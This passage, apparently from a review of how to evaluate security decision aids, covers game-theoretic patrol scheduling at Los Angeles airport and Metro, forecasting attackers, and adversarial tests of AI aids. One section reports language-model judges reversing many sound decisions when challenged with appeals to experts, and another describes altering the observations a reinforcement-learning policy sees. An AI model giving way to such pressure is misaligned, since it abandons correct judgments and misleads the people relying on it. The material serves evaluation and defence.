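| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal |
| Cost to the attacker | What he spends or gives up for each success |
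| Share of decisions flipped | Share of recommendations that differ from those the aid would have given without the attack |
| Net movement towards the target | Share of recommendations that match the attacker's target after the attack, minus the share that match it after a neutral request to reconsider |

The feint with ten attacks on South raises the defender's loss per attack from 2.86 to 3.51. It flips only one recommendation in eleven, and the attacker loses nothing by it. Reporting only the share of flipped recommendations would make the aid look fairly safe, even though it left the more valuable site open exactly when the attacker wanted.

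In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025), Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues at the American research organisation MITRE set out a way to measure how altered inputs affect a decision aid before anyone relies on it. They tested policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulation. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes altered observations as one of the most studied attacks on such policies.

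In the test game, CyberStrike, a policy directs four hackers against a network of eight enemy computers. Some of the computers defend others, and a hacker who attacks a defended one is out for the rest of the game. The policy starts without information about which computers defend which, but one hacker can eavesdrop to find out.

1. The researchers record 10,000 of the policy's decisions, forcing 5% of its actions to be random so that the record covers a wider range of situations.
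2. They change one item in what the policy sees at one moment, leaving the true state of the game alone.
3. If the policy then chooses a different action, they simulate the rest of the game with no further interference.
4. They compare the final result with that of the unaltered game, for example by counting the enemy computers still working.

Bissey and colleagues also set conditions to keep the attacks realistic. The false picture has to be one that could occur in the game, and the change should resemble an error from a faulty sensor. Changes that would badly mislead an expert should be rare, but an attacker may make harmless changes more often. For example, if the policy has already disabled one of two computers, a false report about whether one defends the other shouldn't matter, so a policy that reacts to it has a flaw.

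Eight of the ten most damaging items to alter concerned which computers defended which. The most damaging was whether computer 3 defended computer 2. Altering it could lead the policy to attack computer 2 before dealing with its defender. The damage was greatest at steps 10 and 15, but altering this item in the first two steps of the game tended to backfire, leaving fewer enemy computers working at the end than if nobody had interfered. Because a changed decision can help the user, an evaluator who counts every change as a success for the attacker will overstate the harm.

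The researchers also checked whether an attacker needs access to the policy being attacked. They computed attacks on one policy, each meant to force a particular action, and tried them on the others. Two of the policies were trained with the same algorithm but under different conditions. Under attacks computed on the policy itself, one took the intended action 45.8% of the time and the other 2.3%. Attacks computed on any other policy never forced the intended action on either. For three policies trained with a different algorithm, it made little difference which policy the attack came from. Keeping an aid's internal workings secret may therefore protect some aids but do almost nothing for others.

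CyberStrike is a small game, and each simulated attack changed one item once. An attacker who combined changes might do more damage, so these figures indicate where a policy is weak but don't put an upper limit on the harm. Dabholkar (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, found a similar vulnerability in an agent that directs troops in a simulated battle, where small changes to the battlefield reports lowered its performance.

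### Rare attacks and false alarms

One defence is a detector that warns the user when the data look false. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) models this as a game in which an attacker falsifies reported travel times to send vehicles on slower routes. The detector's alarms are based on the same falsified times. The game penalises false alarms, which matter because there is usually no attack.

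Suppose 1 reading in 10,000 is false, and a detector catches every false reading but also raises an alarm on 1% of genuine ones. Out of a million readings, 100 are false and all of them set off the alarm. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine readings. Only about 1% of the alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of readings that are false, the share of alarms that are real is

P(attack | alarm) = D · p / (D · p + F · (1 − p)),

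where D is the chance of an alarm when a reading is false and F is the chance when it is genuine. Cutting F to 0.1% raises the share of real alarms to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Accuracy is no help here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time, while the detector that catches every attack is right 99% of the time. Cárdenas and Baras recommend plotting the share of attacks detected against the share of alarms that are false. They draw a separate curve for each plausible attack rate p, since the evaluator seldom knows how common attacks will be.

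Test data can hide the problem. If half the readings in a test set are false, just as half the Apontador reviews were spam, about 99% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. A buyer who saw only that figure would expect almost every alarm to be worth investigating.

An attacker can also choose how often to attack. Cárdenas and Baras give the example of a poor detector that catches 75% of attacks and raises an alarm on half of normal events. An operator who investigates every alarm is wrong half the time if there are no attacks, and one who never investigates is always wrong if every event is an attack. An operator who investigates each alarm with probability 4/5 is wrong 40% of the time, however often the attacker attacks. The chance of investigating a normal event is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of missing an attack is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4.

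This uses the same reasoning as the 5/7 plan and gives a guarantee without a forecast of p. But it assumes that the attacker cannot change how reliable the detector is, and it counts a missed attack as no worse than a wasted investigation.

### Arguing with a language model

An attacker can argue with a language model, which he cannot do with a policy trained to play a game. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, studied models that act as judges by choosing the better of two answers to a question. They gave 100 pairs of answers to two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. After each decision, they either repeated the question, asked neutrally for a second look, or challenged the decision. Some challenges expressed doubt, some claimed that outside experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring a particular answer.

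The judges changed only 2 of 200 decisions when the researchers repeated the question, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. They reversed 49% of decisions when a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected, and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts. The appeals to experts also reduced their agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%. An evaluator who only repeated questions would have found the judges extremely reliable. Their stated confidence would not have warned the evaluator either, because it was at least 70 out of 100 for every decision.

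That test had only two answers, so every changed decision was a move to the one the challenger favoured. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second test, in which they picked the favoured answer without regard to the judge's first decision. This time 19.4% of decisions flipped, but the challenges did not move the judges towards the favoured answer overall. The judges chose it 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. These figures imply that about 9% of decisions moved towards the favoured answer and about 11% moved away from it.

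How much this reassures a user depends on the attacker. The first test is more realistic, because a real opponent would have no reason to challenge a decision that already suited him. But in the second test, only about 18% of the decisions that had gone against the favoured answer moved to it, compared with 49% in the first. The effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the test, and 49% is not a general rate for language models.

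Over a sequence of three challenges, the share of decisions that differed from the original rose from 10.2% after an expression of doubt to 39.0% after an appeal to experts, then fell to 18.6% after an argument from evidence. An evaluator who checked only the final decisions would miss many of the reversals, even though a user might have acted on one of them.

The study covers only two related models, both released in 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones that may respond differently. The study also tested only the judges, not whether an opponent could talk a human user out of good advice.

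### An aid that never changes its mind

Dutta and Moharir combine two of their measures into an Evaluation Robustness Score:

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × share of decisions flipped + 0.5 × net movement towards the target).

Movement away from the target counts as zero. The judges scored 0.51 in the first test and 0.90 in the second. A judge that never changed a decision would score a perfect 1, even if half its decisions were wrong. Arguably, the score rewards stubbornness, and an adviser who ignores good objections is dangerous.

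Dutta and Moharir agree that judges should be able to correct mistakes, and their other results show how to test whether they can. When challenged, the judges reversed 54% of the decisions that disagreed with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed. Because 68% of the original decisions agreed with human preferences, most of the reversals (64%) made the decision worse.

An evaluator can subtract the percentage of sound decisions a judge reverses when challenged from the percentage of mistakes it corrects. A judge that never changes its mind scores 0, as does one that gives in to every challenge, while one that corrects every mistake and keeps every sound decision scores 100. These judges scored 9, so whether a decision was right had little bearing on whether they changed it. The test should include some challenges that give a real reason to change the decision and some that don't,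 because even a good judge can't be expected to correct a mistake without a reason.

Measuring performance without manipulation also reveals what a defender loses by using an aid that never adapts. In the patrol game, an aid that always recommends the 5/7 plan is immune to the feint because it learns nothing from where the attacks fall. Against the attacker who struck South thirty times, a defender following this aid did about 86 worse than one guarding South throughout. Reporting this figure next to the 7.14 that the attacker gains by feinting lets the defender decide whether learning is worth the risk.

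## Judging by results in use

An evaluator can compute a plan's expected utility, exploitability and regret at a desk, and can test a copy of the aid for resistance to manipulation. All these methods rely on a description of the situation, usually written by the aid's designers. If the description leaves something out, the aid and its evaluation will share the mistake. Supporters of the fifth criterion therefore want to test the aid where people use it.

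The patrol game shows how much a small omission can matter. The 5/7 plan guarantees an average loss of at most 2.86, but the proof assumes that a patrol sent to North stays there. Suppose North is a busy station where officers spend a fifth of their time away from their post, helping travellers or dealing with an arrest. An attack on North then does 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 5/7) = 4.29 damage on average, so an attacker who has watched the site will choose it. The 5/7 plan is now worse than "always North", which loses at most 4. The best plan guards North five times in six and loses 3.33 on average. Anyone who spent a week with the patrol would have noticed the absences, which no calculation within the original game could have revealed.

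Computer scientists usually evaluate an algorithm by proving that it finds the best solution and measuring how long it takes. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), themselves computer scientists, argue that such results may be largely irrelevant to a security system, because they don't show whether the model's assumptions hold or how people use the output. If a user's mistake makes an airport less safe, it counts against the system even if the software worked correctly.

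Testing in the field has its own problems. Police could compare results with and without an aid by switching it on and off on different days, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The relevant records may be secret, and attacks that never happen leave no record. Two years after its first system went into use, the same research group reported on deployments in *Security Applications* (2009), which adds that laboratory experiments are an unsatisfying substitute for field tests because they leave out features of the real problem.

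*Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security* (Tambe, 2011) recommends combining several methods that have different weaknesses. It also sets a more modest goal, which is to identify the best of the available alternatives, since no security system is perfect. An evaluator can often find strong evidence that one system is better than another without being able to say exactly how much either is worth.

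### Six types of test and seven measures

Taylor and colleagues divide tests into six types:

- Mathematical analysis uses a model to work out what an attacker would do and gain.
- Computational simulation can add details such as the layout of a building and the abilities of its guards.
- Controlled laboratory studies use people as attackers, which allows for irrational choices, but volunteers differ from real attackers.
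- Natural experiments use data from the deployed system without interfering with it, for example by counting foiled attacks.
- Situated studies test the deployed system deliberately. In one kind, a red team of security staff tries to get past the real defences.
- Qualitative expert studies ask specialists to judge the system as a whole.

A red team faces the defences that a real attacker would face, including hidden ones. But some of the guards have to know about the exercise in advance so that nobody gets hurt, which makes it less realistic. Red-team exercises are also expensive and hard to repeat, and a single exercise may not be representative.

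Taylor and colleagues rate mathematical analysis and simulation high for accuracy, and red teams and counts of foiled attacks low. They do so because their definition of accuracy includes precision and repeatability. A calculation gives the same answer every time, but that answer will be wrong if the model leaves out interruptions. An evaluator who chose tests by this rating alone would pick the ones most likely to be based on the designer's assumptions.

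A security system should reduce the number of attacks and the damage they do, at a reasonable cost. Evaluators often cannot measure these directly, so Taylor and colleagues list seven related measures.

| Measure | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | Directly reflects a benefit of the system | Attempts are rare, and some go unnoticed |
| Attacks deterred | May be the system's main benefit | Generally impossible to measure directly |
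| Cost of planning an attack | A higher cost discourages attackers and gives police more chances to find them | Hard to measure, and some attackers have ample resources |
| Resources needed for an attack | Larger groups are easier to detect or infiltrate | The attacker may already have the resources |
| Damage from a successful attack | Fairly easy to estimate | The likeliest attack is still uncertain, and damage may vary widely |
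| Cost of the system | Helps an organisation choose between systems | Has to include effects such as delays to passengers |
| Expert evaluation | Specialists know what tends to work | Opinions are seldom numerical and differ between experts |

By their count, an expert review can inform six of the seven measures, more than any other test, while the number of foiled attacks informs only one. Security agencies also trust expert reviews. When the US aviation authority compared seven ways of assessing airport security, the top-ranked method averaged experts' ratings. But even a review that covers many measures can miss a flaw if all the experts overlook it. The officers who graded CADET's plans failed to notice that it never looked ahead.

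The list should include cost because an effective measure can still be a poor use of money. Taylor and colleagues cite figures showing that American rules on flammable children's clothing cost $1.5 million for each year of life saved. Smoke alarms would have cost about $200,000 for each year of life saved, and about 30% of the children lived in homes without them.

How well these tests work depends on the kind of attack. Fraud is common, and investigators can often establish afterwards which transactions were fraudulent. A company can also run several detection methods on the same live data. An airport has few attacks to learn from and can use only one patrol schedule at a time.

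### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Taylor and colleagues applied their framework to ARMOR, which Los Angeles airport began using in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols in its eight terminals. Before that, police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it between roads in a fixed sequence that an attacker could learn.

In ARMOR's own game model, the attacker knows the probabilities and responds as well as he can. Against him, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams placed uniformly at random. ARMOR's schedule maximises the quantity that Taylor and colleagues compared, so it was certain in advance that no other schedule for the same number of teams would beat it. The calculation shows how large the advantage is, which depends on the values that security experts gave to the terminals. Similarly, in the patrol game, choosing a site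 by tossing a coin loses 5 per attack against an attacker who knows this, compared with 2.86 for the 5/7 plan.

Taylor and colleagues then varied the model's assumptions. ARMOR optimistically assumes that an attacker who finds several targets equally attractive will choose the one that is best for the police. The researchers also tested an attacker who chooses among those targets at random and one who chooses the target that is worst for the police. With one to six dog teams, the police did about equally well in all three cases, so the optimistic assumption was not responsible for ARMOR's good results.

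Taylor and colleagues' check on the payoffs is less reassuring because it scaled the losses at every target by the same factor. They multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four and found that the schedules for one and three checkpoints did not change, while the schedule for two changed only slightly. In the patrol game, losses of 40 and 16 would likewise lead to the same 5/7 plan as losses of 10 and 4. A harder test would change the loss at only one target, or what the attacker hopes to gain. They acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

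ARMOR's schedules also beat uniform random ones in laboratory games with human attackers, but the airport provides much less evidence. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints and made five arrests. Of the 29 weapons listed, 22 came from a single stop. Taylor and colleagues call these data encouraging but not conclusive, and say the checkpoints appear to be catching potential attackers at a high rate. The finds cannot support a claim about a rate without the number of vehicles searched or weapons missed. A driver with a gun may also have had no plan to attack the airport.

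Figures from before 2007 would help only a little. The airport's security budget had grown, so police were running several checkpoints a day instead of one and would probably have found more guns under any schedule. Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing the number of suspects caught at checkpoints with the number caught by other methods over time. This could account for a change in how many suspects came to the airport, but not for the extra checkpoints. The authorities also treat the arrest statistics as sensitive and would not release them to researchers.

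Expert opinion was favourable. The director of the airport police said that ARMOR made travellers safer, and an assistant chief told a Congressional hearing that it deserved part of the credit for better security. In a study, Israeli transport security experts called it a key component of the airport's defences. The police could override ARMOR's schedules but had chosen not to, which Taylor and colleagues take as a sign of confidence. The two police officials had an interest in defending a system they had adopted, but they were also well placed to notice obvious faults.

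Taylor and colleagues list several gaps in this evidence. Nobody had measured what ARMOR cost to deploy, any extra traffic or waiting it caused, or how much time it saved the people who used to write schedules. Researchers had not tested it with a red team, and they had no effective measure of deterrence. Taylor and colleagues still find strong evidence that ARMOR was better than the old schedules or uniform random ones. That conclusion is fair because those alternatives were weak, especially a checkpoint that moved in a fixed sequence. They accept that choosing between ARMOR and a more sophisticated system might require better measures.

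### Why fixed schedules failed on the Metro

Fare evasion is easier to study than terrorism because it happens every day and a failed experiment does little harm. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers, so it relied on officers to check fares on trains and at stations. Researchers built an aid called TRUSTS that gave each team a randomised itinerary, which stayed fixed for the day.

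When the Sheriff's Department tried these itineraries in the field, interruptions disrupted four out of five. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train, and the rest of the itinerary was then often useless. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, redesigned the aid to handle such interruptions.

They used a Markov decision process, a model that lists every situation an officer might be in, the actions available there, and the probability of each situation that could follow. Each situation is a train or station at a particular time, and an action may result in a delay. The solution gives the probability of choosing each action in every situation. An officer who is running late can report the delay on a smartphone and receive a new schedule that starts from that place and time.

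Delle Fave and colleagues compared this adaptive plan with simpler ones in a simulation of six teams on three-hour patrols of the Red Line. With a 5% chance of a ten-minute delay, a plan that officers abandoned after a delay brought in 73.5% of the adaptive plan's revenue. They estimate that the difference across the whole system would be about $6,500 a day, or $2.4 million a year. As the chance of delay rose from 0 to 25%, revenue from the plan that officers abandoned fell by 75.4%, compared with 3.6% for the adaptive plan.

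The effect on fare evasion was even larger. Under the plan that officers abandoned, the share of simulated riders who evaded the fare rose from 11.2% without delays to 74.3% with a 5% chance of delay. The simulated riders knew how often officers would check them and evaded the fare whenever the expected penalty was below the $1.50 ticket price, so a small drop in checks could change many riders' decisions. Real riders do not know these probabilities so precisely and may not all react in the same way. The simulation is good evidence that interruptions can ruin a fixed schedule, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how the riders decide whether to pay.

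### The Metro trial of 2013

In July and August 2013, Delle Fave and colleagues tested the adaptive plan over 21 weekdays on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. Each day, two officers patrolled for up to two hours. They used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniform random schedules on 10. Both types could update after a delay, so the comparison tested the choice of probabilities separately from the ability to adapt. The researchers left out fixed schedules because the Sheriff's Department did not want to risk more failures with them.

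The researchers did not tell the officers which type of schedule they were using. They expected officers to dislike some schedules, so they let officers leave a location that seemed unproductive, choose a better one and request a new schedule from there. The phone recorded these voluntary departures separately from delays.

| | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Minutes of patrol | 855 | 765 |
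| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures per 30 minutes | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings per 30 minutes | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations per 30 minutes | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Voluntary departures | 0 | 8 |
| Updates after delays | 18 | 16 |

Delle Fave and colleagues split the patrols into half-hour segments and gave shorter segments less weight. They then compared the two types of schedule using t-tests, to check whether the differences between averages could easily be due to chance. The differences in warnings, violations, passengers checked and captures (the total of warnings, citations and arrests) were all statistically significant at the 5% level.

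The updates confirmed that delays were a normal part of the job. Together, the officers reported one about every 48 minutes. The delays averaged 12 minutes and never exceeded 20, within the 30 minutes the researchers had allowed for in the model.

The officers' voluntary departures from the random schedules suggest that they thought the game-theoretic schedules were better. According to Delle Fave and colleagues, the departures also made the comparison a harder test for the game-theoretic schedules, because on 8 of the 10 days the officers supplemented the random schedule with their own knowledge. The effect was limited, since they did this only once on each of those days and then received another random schedule.

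Judging by the table, nearly all of the advantage of the game-theoretic schedules came from sending officers where there were more passengers to check, which the aid could do because it had ridership statistics. Officers using these schedules caught 63% more people, but they also checked 59% more passengers. They caught 16.0 people per 100 passengers checked, compared with 15.7 under the random schedules. Officers might have done just as well by going to the busiest stations every day.

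Delle Fave and colleagues argue that a static schedule would become predictable, and passengers would learn where the officers were. This is plausible, but their trial was too short to test it.

The short trial also limits what we can learn from it about game theory. The aid computes a Stackelberg plan, but Delle Fave and colleagues did not think riders could learn the plan's probabilities in 21 days when only one team patrolled for a couple of hours a day. Because the game is zero-sum, the plan is also a maximin plan, so they describe the experiment as a test of a maximin plan against a random one.

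Even so, the trial could not test the guarantee, because that would require riders who had learned the plan and were trying to defeat it. It tested how well the plan worked against riders who mostly kept to their habits, as the attacker in the patrol game did during his thirty strikes on South. Delle Fave and colleagues propose an experiment of about a year to see how riders adapt, but say that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily work.

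Delle Fave and colleagues treat the half-hour segments as independent because officers checked different people in each. But segments from the same day share the same officers and may share an unusually busy or quiet line, so the evidence may be closer to 21 observations than to the 54 half-hours of patrol. They also say in one place that schedules were allocated by week, and in another that they were allocated by pairs of days, with the game-theoretic schedule first. They don't mention assigning schedules to days at random in either place, so other differences between the days could have affected the results.

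The trial still provided information that the simulation could not. About 16% of the passengers checked had no valid ticket, whereas the estimate of $2.4 million a year was based on the assumption that 6% of riders were potential evaders. Delle Fave and colleagues had called the 6% figure conservative, and it was clearly too low for the passengers checked on the Blue Line.

### The counter-terrorism exercise

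*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a large security exercise on the Metro in which the same research group compared its aid with human planners. Eighty security personnel in 14 teams patrolled ten stations over 12 hours. They followed a schedule made by human planners from 9 a.m. to noon and the aid's game-theoretic schedule from 1 to 4 p.m., with the same number of officers and the same 450 minutes of coverage in total. A third patrol tested whether officers could follow the aid's schedule for longer and at a busier time.

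Planners from the Sheriff's Department needed a full day to write their schedule. They gave each station 45 minutes of coverage and let the teams decide which level to patrol, and teams often ended up on the same level. The aid's schedule had as many individual and joint patrols as the planners' schedule, but it specified the levels and sent the most effective teams to the most important stations.

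Security experts at each station rated the patrols every 30 minutes without knowing who had written the schedule. They marked their agreement with 11 statements about security on a scale from 0 to 6. The aid's schedule scored higher on all 11, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Those four were general statements about things like the schedule's efficiency and the feeling of safety it gave.

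If the schedules were equally good, about 0.55 of the 11 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance, on average. Four were significant, well above that average, but the same experts answered all 11 questions, so the answers are not independent evidence. The order of the patrols is a more serious problem. The human schedule always came first, so the officers had three hours of practice at the same stations before they began the aid's schedule. Fatigue, on the other hand, could have hurt their performance on the aid's schedule. Reversing the order on a second day would have helped separate these effects from the quality of the schedules.

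A shorter version of *Security Games in the Field*, published the same year, gives different figures: 23 teams, 8 hours and 12 assertions. The hours may differ because this version leaves out the third patrol, but that does not explain the rest. Here the aid's schedule scored higher on every assertion except one about whether the schedule had stopped officers from completing an action. The observers found that assertion hard to judge because they did not know what the officers were supposed to do.

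No terrorist or red team took part in the exercise, so the ratings show only how the patrols looked to experts. The Sheriff's Department supplied estimates of how much each station mattered for the aid's model, and its staff helped write the assertions. If the department overlooked a weakness, the oversight could have affected both the schedule and its evaluation. The saving in planning time is less doubtful, and it would be valuable to an agency that had to write a new schedule every day during a period of high threat.

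Delle Fave and colleagues also tested a crime-prevention version of the aid for two days, with two teams patrolling 14 stations for two hours a day. The officers issued five citations and made two arrests. Unlike the exercise, this test did not compare the aid with another schedule, so it shows only that officers could follow the aid's instructions and find some offences. Delle Fave and colleagues go further and say it validates their model of opportunistic criminals.

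### Road traffic and wildlife

Traffic police can judge an aid for allocating patrols more easily than airport police can, because accidents and offences are frequent enough to compare one allocation method with another. In *When Security Games Hit Traffic* (2020), Rosenfeld, Maksimov and Kraus report meaningful benefits from an aid that the Israeli traffic police use to allocate units across a large road network. Poaching is also common enough to study, and *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) finds that ranger patrols deter poachers.

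## Can an opponent's choices be forecast well enough to plan on?

If patrols deter poachers, where poachers go next depends partly on where rangers have been, so anyone forecasting poaching must also forecast that reaction. Supporters of expected utility think analysts can often forecast it well enough to act on. Supporters of the worst-case guarantee doubt this, or think the defender can't know when the forecast has stopped working. In the patrol game, "always South" loses 0.86 less per attack than the 5/7 plan if the forecast of 0.2 is right, but 7.14 more once the attacker has learned the plan.

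### Scoring a forecast

A single attack on South doesn't prove a forecast of 0.2 right or wrong, so an evaluator needs a way to score probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the attack falls on North and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

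Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating his true belief. For the Brier score, suppose he believes the chance of an attack on North is q. His expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

He can't do anything about the last term, and the first is zero only when f = q.

Suppose two of ten attacks fall on North, and each of four forecasters gives the same probability every time. The last column shows what a defender would lose per attack by choosing the plan that is best according to each forecast.

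| Forecast for North | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Plan chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | Always South | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.53 | Always North | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | Always North | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.93 | Always South | 2.0 |

On the Brier score, the overconfident forecaster in the last row beats the one who always says 0.5, but he comes last on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Neither score measures whether a forecast leads to the better plan, which matters most to the defender. The forecast of 0.3 scores almost as well as the best one but is on the wrong side of the 2/7 threshold, so it leads to the worse plan, while the overconfident forecast leads to the better one.

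Evaluators also check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Someone who always states the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without ever distinguishing a dangerous day from a safe one. Evaluators measure that ability by ranking accuracy, usually with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with an attack got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But halving every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged, even though it could reverse the advice in the patrol game by turning a forecast of 0.4 into 0.2.

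### When the forecast changes the attack

These scores assume that the event would have been the same whatever the forecaster said. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the name performative prediction to cases where it wouldn't, and the families who buy books to satisfy a school's admission rule are one example. They write D(θ) for the outcomes that follow when people use a model θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits D(θ) better, so that an analyst who refits it to the new data gets the same model back. They prove that repeated refitting leads to a stable model when

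ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model, and β and γ describe how smooth and how curved the forecaster's loss function is. Roughly, refitting works if people react only mildly.

An attacker who watches the patrol will strike the site it leaves open. If the forecast is 0.2, the defender patrols South and the attacker strikes North. If the analyst then raises the forecast enough to move the patrol North, the attacker strikes South. Only a forecast of 2/7 can remain true once the attacker has seen the plan. At 2/7 the defender has no reason to prefer either site and can guard North 5/7 of the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent too. This is the game's equilibrium, and against a perfect opponent it gives the defender only the guarantee. A forecast is therefore useful only if the opponent falls short of perfect play in a predictable way.

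Proper scoring rules also stop reliably rewarding honest forecasts here. Suppose a forecaster cares only about his Brier score, the defender acts on whatever he says, and the attacker watches. If he puts the chance of an attack on North at 0.29, the patrol always guards North, the attacker always strikes South, and he scores 0.08, which is better than the 0.20 the equilibrium forecast would average. But the defender now loses 4 per attack instead of 2.86. Nor can the forecaster fix this by saying that the chance of an attack on North is zero, because the patrol would then guard South and the attacker would strike North. The remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each plan the defender might adopt, π(a | d), and to score only the one for the plan in use. A forecaster who does not choose the plan then has no reason to misreport what he believes.

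### People as attackers in the laboratory

Researchers have tested how far people fall short of perfect play by paying them to play the attacker in a game. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had 218 people play 2,960 games modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and the player chose one to rob. Each door had its own reward if unguarded and its own penalty if guarded. Before choosing, players saw where the pirates had stood in 5 or 20 earlier rounds, saw no earlier rounds, or saw the exact probability of a guard at each door. In the main experiment, players were engineering students who started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point.

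The plans included the one that ARMOR's algorithm would choose, which assumes that players pick the best door for themselves. In one of the four games, this plan left door 1 unguarded. Robbing that door would earn a player only 1 point, compared with 10 at door 7, but the pirates would lose 5. The pirates should have gained an average of 0.39 points a game with this plan. Against people who had seen the exact probabilities, they lost an average of 2.19. Only 12.5% of these people chose the predicted door, the same share as if they had picked at random among the eight doors. With the maximin plan, which doesn't rely on a forecast, the pirates' average loss could not have exceeded 1.63, whichever doors people chose.

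That result counts strongly against one kind of forecast, but a less demanding kind did better. Pita and colleagues built a plan called COBRA on two assumptions: that players might choose any door within 2.5 points of the best, and that people who know little about the guards tend to assume an even spread. In the same game, a version of COBRA lost only 0.33 when players could see the probabilities. In another game, the plan that assumed perfect rationality significantly outperformed all the others when players saw the probabilities. COBRA beat that plan there by 1.35 to 1.50, but only after the researchers had adjusted a setting and recruited 40 new players.

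The zero-sum game is the closest to the patrol game. Exploiting the attackers' belief that guards were evenly spread helped significantly when they had seen five rounds, but not when they had seen twenty or knew the plan. This is some evidence for the supporters of guarantees, because the gain depended on the attackers knowing little about the plan.

### Quantal response

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, replaced the single predicted door with a probability for each. In quantal response, a model from behavioural economics, people choose better options more often but not always. If target i has expected utility Uᵢ for the attacker, he attacks it with probability

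qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σ exp(λUₖ),

where the sum runs over all targets. When λ is 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always picking the best target. The researchers fitted λ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the choices people actually made most probable. From 35 games played by an earlier group, they got 0.55. At that value, people choose a target worth one point more about 1.7 times as often.

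They then recruited new players online for seven sets of payoffs, with ten plans for each. Three guards again protected eight gates, and players saw the probability of a guard at every gate. In one game, choosing gate 1 earned 8 points if it was unguarded and lost 3 if it was guarded. A guard was there 59% of the time, so choosing it was worth about 1.5 points on average. At least 80 people played each game. Players received 50 cents plus one cent per point, and did not learn how they had done until the end.

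Quantal response and perfect rationality predict the same gate as the most likely choice, so they were equally accurate by that measure, and 67% of players chose a different gate. Quantal response was better at predicting how players' choices were spread across the gates. Yang and colleagues measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the predicted and actual share of players at each gate. The error was 0.76 for perfect rationality and 0.22 for quantal response with λ at 0.55. A defender dividing guards among eight gates needs the whole distribution, so an evaluator who compared only the top choices would have missed this improvement.

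It also led to better plans. The quantal-response plans beat the maximin plan on average in all seven games and the plan that assumed perfect rationality in six, and all of these differences were statistically significant. Maximin still generally had the best worst case. The experiment therefore offers support for both forecasting and guarantees, though the gain from forecasting came against people who knew the plan's probabilities.

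The size of the gain depends on the payoffs. Yang and colleagues left out zero-sum games, partly because the deployed security games were not zero-sum. If the attacker in the patrol game chooses by quantal response with λ at 0.55, the best plan guards North with probability 0.77 and loses 2.77 per attack, only 0.09 less than the 5/7 plan. The same plan loses 3.09 against an attacker who best-responds. The defender gains little from exploiting such errors when the guarantee already protects him whatever errors the attacker makes.

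A defender's plan can bring out a habit in opponents that its model omits. Yang and colleagues suspected that people are drawn to the gate with the fewest guards, even if its reward is small. They tested this in four new games in which allowing for the habit would change the plan a good deal. In two of them, the ordinary quantal-response plan lightly guarded a gate where the defender would lose a lot from a robbery, and more than 10% of players chose that gate. When a revised plan guarded it better, nobody chose it, and the defender's results improved significantly. In the other two games, the defender would lose little from a robbery at the lightly guarded gate, and the revision made no clear difference.

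These players had little chance to adapt to a plan. The students learned after each game whether the pirates had caught them, but moved on to a different game, and the online players saw no results until the end. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models for learning from an attacker's past choices but ignoring how he will adapt after those choices succeed or fail. Students and online workers playing for small sums may also differ from people who have spent months preparing a crime.

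Researchers have since fitted much more flexible models to much more data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. But most of those experiments had no opponent in the sense used here, and nobody was trying to prove the forecast wrong.

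### Forecasting poachers

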